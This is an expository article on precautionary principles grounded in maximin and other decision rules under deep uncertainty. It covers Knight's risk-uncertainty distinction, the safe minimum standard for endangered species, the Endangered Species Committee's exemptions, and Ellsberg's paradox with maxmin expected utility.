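# Maximin and catastrophe-avoidance principles for precaution

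## Risk, uncertainty and the maximin rule

A precautionary principle is a rule for acting against a possible harm before anyone has proved that the harm will come. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, trace the idea's first major appearance in an international treaty to 1987, when the countries around the North Sea adopted a version of it to regulate pollutants. Critics have since called such principles vague, paralysing and unscientific. Some defenders respond by limiting precaution to cases where a catastrophe is possible and nobody can put a reliable probability on it. Many of them rely on maximin, the decision-theory rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Economists, philosophers and lawyers have each worked out versions of this narrower idea, for subjects ranging from fisheries to climate change and, lately,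 advanced AI.

A farmer with one field must choose between millet, which tolerates drought, and maize, which yields far more in a wet year but does not tolerate drought.

| | Drought | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Plant millet | 40 | 50 |
| Plant maize | 10 | 100 |

The rows are the acts the farmer can choose. The columns are states, the ways the world may turn out whatever the farmer does. Each cell holds the outcome of one act in one state, and the number is that outcome's utility, or how good it is for the farmer.

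The standard way to choose is by expected utility, the average value of an option's outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If the probability of drought is p, millet has an expected utility of 40p + 50(1 − p), or 50 − 10p, and maize has 10p + 100(1 − p), or 100 − 90p. At a 20% chance of drought, maize has the higher expected utility, 82 to 48. At 70%, millet does, 43 to 37. The two are equal at 62.5%, so the farmer only needs to know whether the chance of drought is above or below that.

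### Where the probabilities come from

If the farmer has eighty years of rainfall records and no reason to think the climate has shifted, p is simply the share of dry years. Decision theorists call this risk, because the possible outcomes and their probabilities are both known. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the American economist Frank Knight (1921) made the classic case that much of life is different. In his first example, champagne producers can't tell which bottles will burst, but a nearly constant share of them does, so the loss becomes a fixed cost like labour or glass. Fire insurance works the same way, by pooling the buildings of many owners. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory, however, will estimate the result, and probably also how far to trust that estimate, but there are too few similar decisions to base either estimate on a frequency. Knight proposed to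 keep the word "risk" for the measurable cases and to call the others "uncertainty".

John Maynard Keynes argued in the same year that some probabilities have no numerical value and that some cannot even be ranked against each other. His best-known examples came later, when *The General Theory of Employment* (Keynes, 1937) contrasted roulette with the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead. Of the war and the copper price he wrote, "We simply do not know." He added that people still have to act, and so behave as if they had weighed each possible outcome by its probability.

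Deep uncertainty is the modern name for the condition Knight and Keynes described, in which people can name the outcomes but cannot give them reliable probabilities. *An Introduction to Decision Theory*, by Peterson, illustrates it with the first human heart transplant. In 1967 the surgeon Christiaan Barnard offered the operation to Louis Washkansky, who was dying of heart disease. Barnard's method had worked fairly well on animals, but nobody had tried it on a person, so any figure for the chance of success would have been meaningless. Washkansky could still choose easily. He would soon die without the operation and at worst would die with it, so surgery was at least as good however it turned out.

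After thousands of transplants, the same choice has become one of risk. In the statistics Peterson gives, 71.2% of patients live on average 14.8 years after the operation, 13.9% live 3.9 years, 7.8% live 2.1 years and 7.1% die within weeks. The weighted average is about 11 years, against roughly 1.5 for a patient who declines. Deep uncertainty can therefore be temporary, ending as cases accumulate, but this does not help when the first bad case would leave no later ones to learn from.

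Between risk and deep uncertainty lies bounded uncertainty, where people know only that a probability falls within some range. Suppose forecasters can tell the farmer that the chance of drought is somewhere between 10% and 40%, and nothing more. Every value in that range is below 62.5%, so maize has the higher expected utility throughout and the missing precision does no harm. A range of 50% to 80% straddles the threshold, and the calculation gives no verdict. Ignorance is worse than any of these, because some of the outcomes are missing from the table. Manufacturers who put chlorofluorocarbons into refrigerators in the 1930s could not have entered damage to the ozone layer as a possible result, since chemists did not propose the mechanism until 1974. (Usage varies: Peterson calls Washkansky's choice a decision under ignorance, meaning only that it had no probabilities.)

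Knight distinguished measurable risk from uncertainty to explain profit. Businesses can turn measurable risks into costs by grouping them, and entrepreneurs earn their income from the uncertainty that cannot be grouped. Knight thought the distinction made no difference to conduct in a single case, because people express their best guess as a probability and treat it like any other. Defenders of precaution are mostly concerned with one-off cases, and they want the absence of probabilities to change what people should do. They therefore had to look beyond Knight for an argument that the distinction matters for choice.

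### Four rules that need no probabilities

Now suppose the farmer has no usable figure for p. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for this situation, and they lead to different choices even on the farmer's table.

A farmer who follows maximin compares the worst outcomes, 40 for millet and 10 for maize, and plants millet. Maximax, the optimist's counterpart, is the rule of choosing the option whose best possible outcome is highest. A farmer who follows it compares 50 for millet with 100 for maize and plants maize.

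Under minimax regret, an option's regret in each state is how far it falls short of the best option for that state. The rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. In a drought, maize falls 30 short of millet, and in a wet year, millet falls 50 short of maize. The largest regret is therefore 30 for maize and 50 for millet, so a farmer following the rule plants maize. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) connect the rule with Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, and recommend it to elected officials who may have to justify a decision after the fact.

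Finally, under the principle of insufficient reason, the farmer treats all states as equally likely and maximises expected utility. Millet averages 45 and maize 55, so the farmer again chooses maize.

The last two rules agree because the table has only two acts and two states. If one act is better by a in one state and the other act is better by b in the other state, both rules compare a with b. With a third state, they can disagree. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gave an example in 1997, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* sets out in full. A lake seems to be dying, and officials can add iron acetate or do nothing. Scientists hold three opinions: the treatment will save the lake, the lake will recover by itself, or the lake will die regardless. The death of the lake counts as −12, and the treatment's harm to animals that drink the water counts as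 −5.

| | Treatment works | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Officials who follow maximin do nothing, since −12 is a better worst case than −17. Maximax leads to the same choice (0 against −5), and so does the principle of insufficient reason (an average of −8 against −9). They treat the lake only under minimax regret. Treating it carries a maximum regret of 5, if the treatment proves useless, while doing nothing carries a maximum regret of 7, if the treatment would have worked.

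Writers on precaution have disagreed about which of these choices is precautionary. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chisholm and Clarke argued in 1993 for minimax regret because it gives some weight to forgone benefits. Hansson replied that taking precautions means avoiding bad outcomes, above all the worst ones, which points to maximin. His reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of "precaution". But because maximin depends only on the worst outcome of each option, the officials in his example do nothing, even though one of the three opinions before them is that they could save the lake. Maximin also requires only a ranking of outcomes from best to worst, while minimax regret involves subtraction and so requires numbers that measure how much better one outcome is than another.

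Maximin compares options only by their worst outcomes, which can lead to absurd choices. If one option yields 7 in the first state and 6 in the second, while another yields 15 and 5, anyone who follows maximin chooses the first option, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. If the first state had a probability of 99%, the expected utilities would be 6.99 and 14.9. People who base precaution on maximin therefore attach conditions to it, starting with those John Rawls set out in 1971.

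### Why not assume equal chances?

The principle of insufficient reason looks like the moderate choice, since every cell of the table counts. Knight himself conceded that someone who bets on a ball from an urn of red and black balls, without knowing the mix, has to act as if the colours were equally likely. The trouble is that "equally likely" depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Let the farmer split drought into "mild drought" and "severe drought", with the same harvests in both. There are now three states, each gets a probability of one third, and drought as a whole has risen from one half to two thirds. That is past the 62.5% threshold. Millet now averages 43.3 and maize 40, so the farmer switches crops after learning nothing about the weather. (Maximin and minimax regret give the same answers as before, because a repeated column changes no worst case and no largest regret.)

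*Problems for Probability* uses an example from Keynes to criticise the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to prefer any of them. Someone who has not seen a book has no reason to think its cover is red rather than not red, so red gets a probability of one half. By the same reasoning, black and blue each get one half, and the three probabilities add up to one and a half, although the total cannot exceed one. Norton shows that dividing the possibilities as finely as possible and spreading the probability evenly does not solve the problem. Colours form a continuum with no finest division, and an even spread over wavelengths of light is uneven over frequencies, although both describe the same colours equally well. He argues that the principle conflates two ideas. One should not prefer a possibility without a reason, but it does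 not follow that equal probabilities are the right way to express having no preference.

### The form of a precautionary principle

The rules so far are for individual choices. The principles that governments and campaigners have adopted are looser, but they share three parts, which the philosopher Neil Manson identified and Turner and Hartzell take as their starting point: a damage condition, which specifies the harm; a knowledge condition, which specifies how much anyone must know about the link between the activity and the harm; and a remedy.

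Two well-known texts specify these parts differently. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty shall not be a reason for postponing cost-effective measures. At the Wingspread Conference of 1998, a group of around 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists went further on every count. They concluded that any threat of harm to human health or the environment is enough to trigger precaution, and that precautionary measures "should be taken" even if some causal links remain unproven. The Rio wording requires very little. As Turner and Hartzell point out, a government that does nothing complies with it, provided it does not give scientific uncertainty as its reason.

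The Wingspread wording does require something, but this creates a different problem. If any harm counts, slight evidence is enough, and the remedy is to abstain from the activity, then the principle gives no guidance when every option, including inaction, carries some danger, because it rules them all out. For example, genetically modified crops might damage the environment, so the principle forbids farmers to plant them. But withholding the crops might leave people hungry, which is a threat to human health, so the principle forbids that too. Turner and Hartzell observe that every precaution has drawbacks, even abstaining. Manson made a version of this objection even to principles limited to catastrophes, if a bare possibility is enough to trigger them.

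A natural response is to require a more serious threat before the rule applies. Suppose that maize in a drought means famine, so that its value in the farmer's table falls from 10 to −1,000. Maximin still favours millet, but now so do minimax regret (a possible shortfall of 50 for millet against 1,040 for maize) and insufficient reason (an average of 45 against −450). Only maximax favours maize. Expected utility now favours millet whenever the probability of drought exceeds about 4.6%, down from 62.5%, so it conflicts with maximin only below that figure. If good records put the chance of drought at one in a thousand, maize would again have the higher expected utility, by 98.9 to about 50, and a farmer who held to maximin would give up almost half of that to avoid a remote danger. If no such records exist, nobody can show that the chance is that low, and the case for planting millet is much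 harder to dismiss.

The size of the disaster and the lack of a trustworthy probability both matter in that example. Conservation economists began to develop the strategy of limiting precaution to cases that combine catastrophic stakes with deep uncertainty in the 1950s, when they asked how far a society should let a renewable resource run down.

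## Safe minimum standards in conservation economics, from 1952

The economist Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup, who began this work, was born in Germany in 1906. He grew disaffected with the Nazi regime, travelled to the United States on a Rockefeller fellowship and joined the University of California in 1938. *Siegfried Von Ciriacy-Wantrup and His Safe Minimum Standard of Conservation* (Vaughn, 1997) traces his ideas to German farm management, which treated looking after the soil as part of running a farm well. He saw conservation as a question of when to use a resource, not as leaving it unused. In his book *Resource Conservation* (1952), he proposed a limit on how much of that use a society may bring forward, which he called the safe minimum standard.

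### A floor above the critical zone

The standard applies to renewable resources that people can deplete past the point of recovery, such as fish, soil, groundwater and wild species. Ciriacy-Wantrup defined that point economically, so depletion counts as irreversible once restoring the resource would cost more than it is worth. Seidl and Tisdell (2000) explain in *Neglected Features of the Safe Minimum Standard* that this can happen while recovery is still biologically possible. The economic point can also shift as technology, people's preferences and social institutions change.

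Suppose a herring stock stands at 100,000 tonnes (the figures are invented). Below 10,000 tonnes, the herring can no longer sustain themselves, and the loss is biologically irreversible. Between 10,000 and 30,000 tonnes, they could recover, but only if the fleet stayed in port for so many years that nobody would think it worth the money. The economic threshold is therefore 30,000 tonnes. Nobody knows the exact threshold, however, and recovery becomes slow and expensive well before the stock reaches it. The critical zone is the range just above the threshold, say from 30,000 to 45,000 tonnes. Ciriacy-Wantrup's rule is to stay out of this zone, which puts the floor at 45,000 tonnes.

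The managers then look for the cheapest way to keep the stock above the floor. If a closed season would cost the fleet 2 million a year and a quota 3 million, and both would work, they choose the closed season. Ciriacy-Wantrup preferred to express the standard as a set of practices, such as a closed season, because he thought conditions in the critical zone were too varied and complex for a single number. Seidl and Tisdell point out that communities with shared resources often do the same, limiting how, when and where people may fish but not the total catch.

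Ciriacy-Wantrup accepted the usual aim of conservation economics, the greatest net benefit over time, as a theoretical benchmark. But he didn't believe anyone could calculate it when a loss might be permanent and the uncertainty was of the kind Knight called unmeasurable. His case for the safe minimum standard compares a cost that people can roughly estimate with a loss that they cannot. He expected the cost to be small if people acted early, since better land use or education would often be enough. The loss might be very large, because a society that keeps losing species and soils has fewer ways to adapt later, and he connected this narrowing with the stagnation and death of civilisations. He called the standard a "conceptual relative of the min-max solution" in game theory, in which a player minimises the largest possible loss, which is the maximin rule applied to losses.

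In 1970 he and his colleague Phillips applied the reasoning to California's tule elk, which had dwindled to between 250 and 300 animals. According to Rogers and Sinden's *The Safe Minimum Standard for Environmental Choices* (1993), the two concluded that the greatest possible losses from letting the elk die out were large relative to the cost of making sure it survived.

### Playing against nature

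The idea became widely known through *Endangered Species and Uncertainty* (Bishop 1978), which modelled the choice as a game between society and nature. Society either preserves a species or develops its habitat and loses it. Nature determines whether the species will turn out to be valuable, and nobody can say beforehand how likely that is. An earlier working paper, *The Economics of Endangered Species* (Bishop 1977), gave the horseshoe crab as an example. People had considered it a pest for years, and some American states had paid bounties for killing it, before medical researchers found that they could use it to detect bacterial toxins.

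Rogers and Sinden set out this kind of game in symbols for a forest that loggers want to cut. B is the benefit of logging, and L is the loss to society if it turns out to need a species that logging has wiped out. With B at 10 and L at 100, and with higher numbers better, the table looks like this:

| | Species never needed | Species needed |
|---|---|---|
| Log the forest | B = 10 | B − L = −90 |
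| Preserve the species | 0 | 0 |

Maximin favours preservation, since 0 is a better worst case than −90. It would do so even if logging were worth 99. Bishop pointed out that if the worst possible loss from the extinction of the California condor were $300 million, a strict follower of the rule would spend $299,999,999 to prevent it, however remote the danger. People do not behave like that when they drive cars or buy insurance, and he did not think that society should either. He also doubted that anyone could fill in the table, because the game requires players to know every payoff and nobody knows what L is for a condor.

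Bishop proposed that society should avoid extinction unless the social cost of doing so is unacceptably large. Similarly, a homeowner insures against fire if the premium is modest but accepts the risk if the premium is ruinous. Bishop credited this comparison to Ciriacy-Wantrup's later work, although *Resource Conservation* had called for meeting the standard "under all conditions". The proviso eases both difficulties when preservation is cheap, but not when it is expensive. If preservation is cheap, nobody has to give up much to avoid a remote danger, and L can be very uncertain as long as it clearly exceeds a small B. Rawls had attached a similar condition to maximin a few years earlier, requiring that the chooser care little about the gains given up by taking the cautious option.

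### The same rule, opposite choices

In 1991 Ready and Bishop, in *Endangered species and the safe minimum standard*, found a worse problem, one that remains even when preservation is cheap. The table above describes what they called the insurance game. The species would certainly help if a certain disease broke out, and the uncertainty is about whether it will. In their lottery game the disease is certain to come, and the uncertainty is about whether the species holds a cure. Both games are plausible descriptions of the same decision. If zero now stands for a world with the disease and no cure, the lottery game has these payoffs:

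| | Species holds a cure | Species holds no cure |
|---|---|---|
| Log the forest | B = 10 | B = 10 |
| Preserve the species | L = 100 | 0 |

The worst outcome of logging is now 10 and the worst outcome of preservation is 0, so maximin favours logging. It would do so even if the timber were worth only one dollar. A society that follows maximin would pay almost any amount below L to keep a species in the insurance game, but nothing to keep it in the lottery game. Ready and Bishop concluded that the safe minimum standard, despite its intuitive appeal, "cannot be motivated by game theory".

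The reversal occurs because the two games have different worst cases. In the insurance game, the worst case is having lost a species that would have helped, and preserving the species prevents this. In the lottery game, the worst case is a disease that the species cannot cure, so preserving it only means forgoing timber. In Hansson's dying lake example, which has the same structure, officials who follow maximin withhold the treatment because the lake might die anyway.

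People deciding about a real forest would face both kinds of uncertainty at once. With a healthy society that leaves the forest standing as the zero point, the combined table is:

| | No disease | Disease, species cures it | Disease, no cure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the forest | 10 | −90 | −90 |
| Preserve the species | 0 | 0 | −100 |

Maximin favours logging because its worst outcome is −90 and preservation's is −100, even if the last column is extremely unlikely. Preservation has the better outcome only in the middle column, which maximin gives no weight. This seriously limits maximin as a basis for precaution, because most precautions can fail. The rule can count against a precaution that would probably prevent a disaster if the disaster might still happen despite it.

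In *Uncertainty, risk aversion, and the game theoretic foundations*, Palmini (1999) defended the link between game theory and the standard by replacing maximin with minimax regret, which chooses the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. In the insurance game, logging has a regret of 90 if society needs the species, and preservation has a regret of 10 if it doesn't. The largest regrets are also 90 and 10 in the lottery game and the combined table, so minimax regret favors preservation in all three.

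Palmini preferred this rule because it passes a test of decision rules proposed by the mathematician John Milnor, which requires that a bonus paid in one state, whatever anyone chooses, not affect the choice. Maximin fails the test, and the two games are an example. Adding 100 to both entries in the "species needed" column of the insurance table produces the lottery table, with its columns in the opposite order. The bonus changes which option has the better worst outcome, but it doesn't change any regret, because a regret is the difference between two entries in the same column.

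The cost of preservation still matters under Palmini's rule, and he described the standard as contingent on the size of the development benefits forgone. In these tables the largest regret is B for preservation and L − B for logging, so the rule favours preservation as long as B is less than half of L. Logging worth 60 would go ahead, even though maximin would forbid it in the insurance game. Someone who maximised expected utility, and put the probability of needing the species at p, would preserve it only if B were less than p times L. In the insurance game, Palmini's rule therefore gives the same answer as maximising expected utility with p set at one half, which is a high probability for an obscure beetle. If the true chance were 1%, the two rules would give different answers for every project worth between 1 and 50.

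Seidl and Tisdell disagree, arguing that the choices of game and rule both involve value judgements and that minimax regret still requires estimates of losses that nobody can measure. Palmini did show that a consistent rule can support the standard in both games. But that rule is not maximin, so his defence does not help those who want precaution to depend only on the worst case.

### When the cost is too high

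Bishop treated the limit on cost as a question of distribution between generations, which economists could inform but not settle. Bishop estimated that applying the standard to the condor, then down to about 50 birds, would cost less than $3 million a year, mostly from leaving oil in the ground. That was around 1% of what Americans spent on chewing gum. The comparison shows that the country could afford to save the condor, but almost any single species would pass the same test. Bishop raised the cumulative cost of saving many species as an issue for further research.

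Alan Randall and Michael Farmer proposed a decision procedure in 1995. According to Bishop and Scott's *The Safe Minimum Standard of Conservation and Environmental Economics*, Randall and Farmer wanted to take biodiversity out of routine trade-offs, in which giving up 90 cents' worth of it for a dollar's worth of ground beef counts as a gain. A society could still let a species go, but only after an "extraordinary decision process" that was "serious and searching". On this view, a cost is unacceptably large if that process finds it so. They examined three major schools of ethics and argued that all of them support considering such standards for the sake of future generations. They left open how far to enforce the standard when it conflicts with other goals.

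Another approach is to ask the people affected. Rogers and Sinden surveyed two towns in New South Wales about 561 hectares of old-growth forest that sheltered 18 rare or threatened species. Preserving the forest would cost the region $900,000 in income and four jobs. In Armidale, some 200 kilometres away, 95% of 80 respondents thought that losing the species would be the greater loss. In Dorrigo, where about half of the 50 respondents were directly involved in the timber industry, 58% thought so. When the interviewers raised the cost, about half of the Armidale group said they would accept any loss of income, however large, while 44% of the Dorrigo group would accept none. Rogers and Sinden doubted that people meant "any loss" literally, and took the answer partly as a call for better forest management. The samples were small and nobody had to pay, but the gap between the towns suggests that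 what counts as unacceptable depends a good deal on who bears the cost.

Seidl and Tisdell complain that attention to cost made economists forget the critical zone. They say several authors, including Rogers and Sinden, wrote as if scientists could calculate the threshold and society could safely approach it. Rogers and Sinden placed the standard just above the point of extinction. This would lower the herring floor from 45,000 tonnes to a little over 10,000, and any error in the biologists' estimate could wipe out the stock. Seidl and Tisdell also cite a 1994 analysis by Charles Perrings and David Pearce, which found that where damage jumps suddenly at a threshold, a society that maximises net benefit will run its activity almost up to that point. Perrings and Pearce concluded that economists cannot derive the margin of safety to leave below the threshold from the usual economic objectives,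 and that choosing it is essentially an ethical judgement.

Seidl and Tisdell also doubt that the standard is still cheap to meet. In the 1950s most conservation problems were local, and Ciriacy-Wantrup could reasonably assume that most resource uses already met it. With more ecosystems under strain, avoiding every critical zone may cost much more, and his argument depended on the cost being small.

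### An exemption in law

The United States has had a minimum standard for protecting species, with an exemption, since 1978. The Endangered Species Act of 1973 forbids federal agencies from taking actions likely to jeopardise the survival of a listed species. In 1978 the Supreme Court applied the Act to stop a nearly finished dam in Tennessee that threatened a small fish, the snail darter. Congress responded by creating the Endangered Species Committee, a panel of senior officials often called the God Squad, which can exempt a project from the Act. The committee's main test resembles the proviso that Bishop published that year. The project must have no reasonable alternative, and its benefits must clearly outweigh those of other courses that would conserve the species. The committee must also grant any exemption that the Secretary of Defense finds necessary for national security. In 1979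 the committee refused to exempt the dam, but Congress then passed a separate law that allowed it to be finished.

On 31 March 2026 the committee exempted oil and gas activities in the Gulf of Mexico. Wyner (2026), in *Don’t let Trump and Big Oil wipe out endangered species*, a page for the campaign group Earthjustice Action, reports that the members met for 15 minutes, took no public input and voted unanimously. Opponents had already sued over the government's 2025 review of how the industry would affect protected wildlife. In June a federal judge dismissed the case, ruling that the exemption had made it moot, according to Farah (2026) in *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis*. Jones (2026), in *Gulf Energy Development Ruling Raises Risks*, points out that the dismissal left the scientific dispute unresolved. House Democrats have introduced a bill to restore the protections.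 In October, Grist's *Trump is gutting the Endangered Species Act* (2026) warned that hundreds of imperilled species could face greater threats from industry and development.

If Wyner's account is right, the committee's meeting fell far short of the searching process that Randall and Farmer had in mind. Their answer to the question of cost depends on the quality of the deliberation, which a legal power to grant exemptions does not guarantee.

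### Why most economists were unconvinced

Bishop and Scott found few published criticisms of the standard, because mainstream economists mostly ignored it. They pieced together the reasons from private conversations and inference. One was doubt that extinctions could cause large losses. In 1996 the economists David Simpson and Amy Craft estimated that one more species is worth about $33,000 to drug research, under assumptions that favoured a high figure, including a discount rate of 3%. This is roughly a ninetieth of the $3 million a year that Bishop had estimated for the condor, even before adjusting for inflation. Simpson and Craft put the loss from the extinction of a quarter of all species at $111 billion in present value, or about 0.01% of projected gross world product. They argued that species are so abundant that losing a few more makes little difference to the search for drugs.

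Bishop and Scott replied that the estimate covers only pharmaceuticals, leaving out crops, energy and the ecosystems that support life. It also assumes that one drug can readily replace another. Simpson and Craft had remarked that aspirin helps with some symptoms of AIDS but does not cure it, and Bishop and Scott objected that this would be little comfort to patients. In 1999 Craft and Simpson tried a model that did not require close substitutes, and concluded that the value of a species depends on the model and the figures used.

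These replies weaken the estimate, but they do not show that losing a typical species would be a catastrophe. When Ciriacy-Wantrup warned of the death of civilisations, he was writing about the loss of more and more species and land. The case for the standard is therefore stronger for whole groups of species and the ecosystems they sustain than for single species, which Bishop considers one at a time in his game.

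Some economists also took the standard for command-and-control regulation, which dictates methods and drives up costs. Bishop and Scott answer that it is a target, which a government could pursue with taxes or subsidies if those worked better. Others objected to bringing fairness between generations into economic analysis. But leaving it out has consequences too, since at a discount rate of 3% a dollar lost a century from now counts for about five cents today. Bishop and Scott prefer to compare the present generation to a trustee. American courts expect trustees to be more careful with other people's property than business owners might be with their own, and to put preserving it ahead of making it grow. The comparison supports caution, although a trustee who must also provide for people alive today still has to decide how much to spend on it.

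The last disagreement is about probability. Mainstream economists would assign subjective probabilities to the outcomes, calculate expected utility and allow for risk aversion. Bishop and Scott argue that decisions about species often involve what they call nescience, in which people lack probabilities, cannot list all the possible outcomes and often cannot value the ones they can list. Refrigerator manufacturers were in much the same position, since they could not have foreseen damage to the ozone layer. Subjective probabilities don't solve the problem, because the probabilities of the listed outcomes should add up to one minus the probability of a surprise, and nobody knows how likely a surprise is.

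Nescience is also a problem for maximin, because nobody can identify the worst outcome from an incomplete list. Bishop and Scott concede that it is probably not enough to base a choice on the worst conceivable consequence. They suggest the standard as a rule of thumb for people who know too little to optimise, and admit that there is not yet a proper theory of choice under nescience. They had firmer support for a less extreme case, in which people can assign rough probabilities to the outcomes but do not trust them. Other economists had already worked out axioms under which it can be rational for such people to choose by the worst case.

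## Ambiguity aversion and maxmin expected utility, from 1961

Anyone who limits precaution to deep uncertainty has to show that it exists, and many economists in the mid-twentieth century thought it did not. Their reasoning goes back to the British philosopher Frank Ramsey, who proposed in 1926 to measure beliefs by bets. Someone who would rather stake a $100 prize on England winning a cricket match than on Australia winning it presumably thinks England more likely to win, and further bets can put a number on that belief. In 1954 Savage drew up axioms for rational choice and proved that anyone who satisfies them acts as if maximising expected utility with a single probability for each event. The proof also covers events with no track record. In his textbook *Price Theory*, Milton Friedman therefore rejected Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty, and held that economists may treat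 people as if they gave a numerical probability to every conceivable event.

The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster replied that such numbers may exist and still be useless as a guide to action. A political scientist who had to bet on whether Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000 would come up with a probability, but nobody would act on it. Followers of Savage can answer that people have to act on something, and that a poor best guess is better than none. Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, had already raised an objection that is harder to answer when he argued that in some situations reasonable people do not act as if they had probabilities at all.

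### Ellsberg's urn

Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) describes an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random, and there are four possible bets.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60 balls) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
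| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Most of the people Ellsberg asked preferred a bet on red to a bet on black. They also preferred a bet on black or yellow to a bet on red or yellow. Both times they chose the bet whose chance of winning they knew, which was one third for red and two thirds for black or yellow.

Suppose these people assigned probabilities r, b and y to red, black and yellow. If they prefer red to black, r must be greater than b. If they prefer black or yellow to red or yellow, b + y must be greater than r + y, so b must be greater than r. No numbers satisfy both conditions. Changing the utilities doesn't help, because every bet has the same two prizes.

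The choices violate Savage's sure-thing principle, which requires that a choice between two options not depend on states in which both have the same outcome. The bets on red and black both pay nothing if the ball is yellow. If both paid $100 on yellow instead, they would become bets on "red or yellow" and "black or yellow", so someone who preferred red to black should also prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow". The principle is close to Milnor's test, which Palmini used against maximin.

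Maximin does not explain the choices either. Every bet has a worst outcome of $0, so someone following the rule would be indifferent among all four. Minimax regret fails too, because the regrets are the same in both pairs. These rules were designed for people who know nothing about the probabilities, but Ellsberg's subjects knew that a third of the balls were red.

Ellsberg concluded that his respondents cared about the quality of their information. He called information ambiguous when it was scanty, unreliable or conflicting, so that people had little confidence in any one estimate. Economists now call a preference for known probabilities over unknown ones ambiguity aversion.

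Ellsberg tried the bets on leading theorists. Paul Samuelson and Gérard Debreu followed the axioms. Jacob Marschak broke them cheerfully, and Howard Raiffa broke them but felt guilty. Savage himself broke them when Ellsberg last tested him and, on reflection, stood by his choices.

### How common the preference is

Ellsberg gathered these answers informally, but several later experimenters found the same preference in most of their subjects. Experimental results that Colin Camerer reviewed in 1999 suggest that people will give up about 10% of a bet's expected value to avoid ambiguity, or about $5 on an even chance of winning $100.

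Other experiments have found much less ambiguity aversion. In *Ambiguity Attitudes*, Charness, Karni and Levin (2012) suspected that earlier subjects were simply wary of being cheated. An experimenter who offers a bet on black and also fills the urn could save money by leaving out the black balls. So they let students choose their own colour. Each envelope held 36 slips, 9 to 14 of them red and the rest green or blue in unknown numbers. A correct bet won $10. Someone neutral about ambiguity should bet on green or blue when there are fewer than 12 red slips and on red when there are more.

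About 60% of the students did so. Only 8% were ambiguity-averse, betting on red even when there were 11 or fewer, and 12% preferred the unknown colours even when there were 13. The remaining 20% or so showed no consistent pattern. When the experimenters took away the choice of colour, ambiguity-averse choices became significantly more common, as the suspicion theory predicts.

Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve (2012), in *How much ambiguity aversion?*, varied the chance of drawing red until their subjects were indifferent between the bets, and also found weaker aversion than many earlier studies had. In *Estimating ambiguity aversion in a portfolio choice experiment*, subjects divided money among three assets, one of which had a known probability of paying. Most subjects' choices were statistically consistent with expected utility. Ambiguity aversion is therefore real, but its strength depends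 on how experimenters set up the bets. It is also far from universal, so defenders of precaution cannot base their case on the claim that everyone is averse to ambiguity.

### Choosing by the worst prior

Ellsberg's own explanation was that people have a best guess about the urn but don't fully trust it. They therefore also consider how badly a bet might do under other distributions that seem reasonable. He combined the two considerations in an index:

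ρ × (expected utility on the best guess) + (1 − ρ) × (lowest reasonable expected utility)

The weight ρ runs from 0 to 1 and measures confidence in the best guess. Suppose winning $100 has a utility of 6, winning nothing has a utility of 0, and the best guess is that black and yellow are equally common.

| Bet | On the best guess | Lowest | Index with ρ = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 2 | 2 |
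| Black | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red or yellow | 4 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Black or yellow | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A bet on black does worst if there are no black balls, and a bet on red or yellow does worst if there are no yellow ones. The usual choices follow for any ρ below 1.

Ellsberg did not derive his index from axioms, so Savage's theory still had the firmer foundation. The Israeli economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler provided axioms for a simpler rule in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986), which appeared as a journal article in 1989. A prior is an assignment of probabilities to the states, and the set of priors, C, contains all those that the decision-maker treats as possible. The value of an option f is

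V(f) = min { E_p[u(f)] : p in C }

where u is utility and E_p is the average calculated with prior p. In words, one works out the option's expected utility under every prior in the set and keeps the lowest. The rule, maxmin expected utility, is to choose the option for which this lowest figure is highest. For the urn, C contains every prior that gives red one third and splits the other two thirds between black and yellow. The values are those in the "Lowest" column, so red beats black by 2 to 0, and black or yellow beats red or yellow by 4 to 2.

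Most of the axioms are standard. The decision-maker can rank all options consistently, small changes in probability do not cause jumps in the ranking, and an option that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. The axioms differ from Savage's in how preferences respond to mixing. In the usual theory, someone who prefers f to g should also prefer a coin toss between f and a third option h to a coin toss between g and h, whatever h is. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when h is equally good in every state, and call this weaker axiom certainty-independence.

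The urn shows why Gilboa and Schmeidler weakened the requirement. Take someone who prefers red to black, and replace each bet half the time with a bet on yellow. Black mixed with yellow now has an expected utility of 2 however the 60 balls divide, because fewer black balls means more yellow ones. Red mixed with yellow can fall to 1. The preference reverses because yellow hedges black but not red. A prize that is the same in every state hedges nothing, so mixing it in gives no reason to switch. The other new axiom, uncertainty aversion, is that if two options are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person satisfies all these axioms exactly when the formula represents the person's choices for some utility function and some set of priors.

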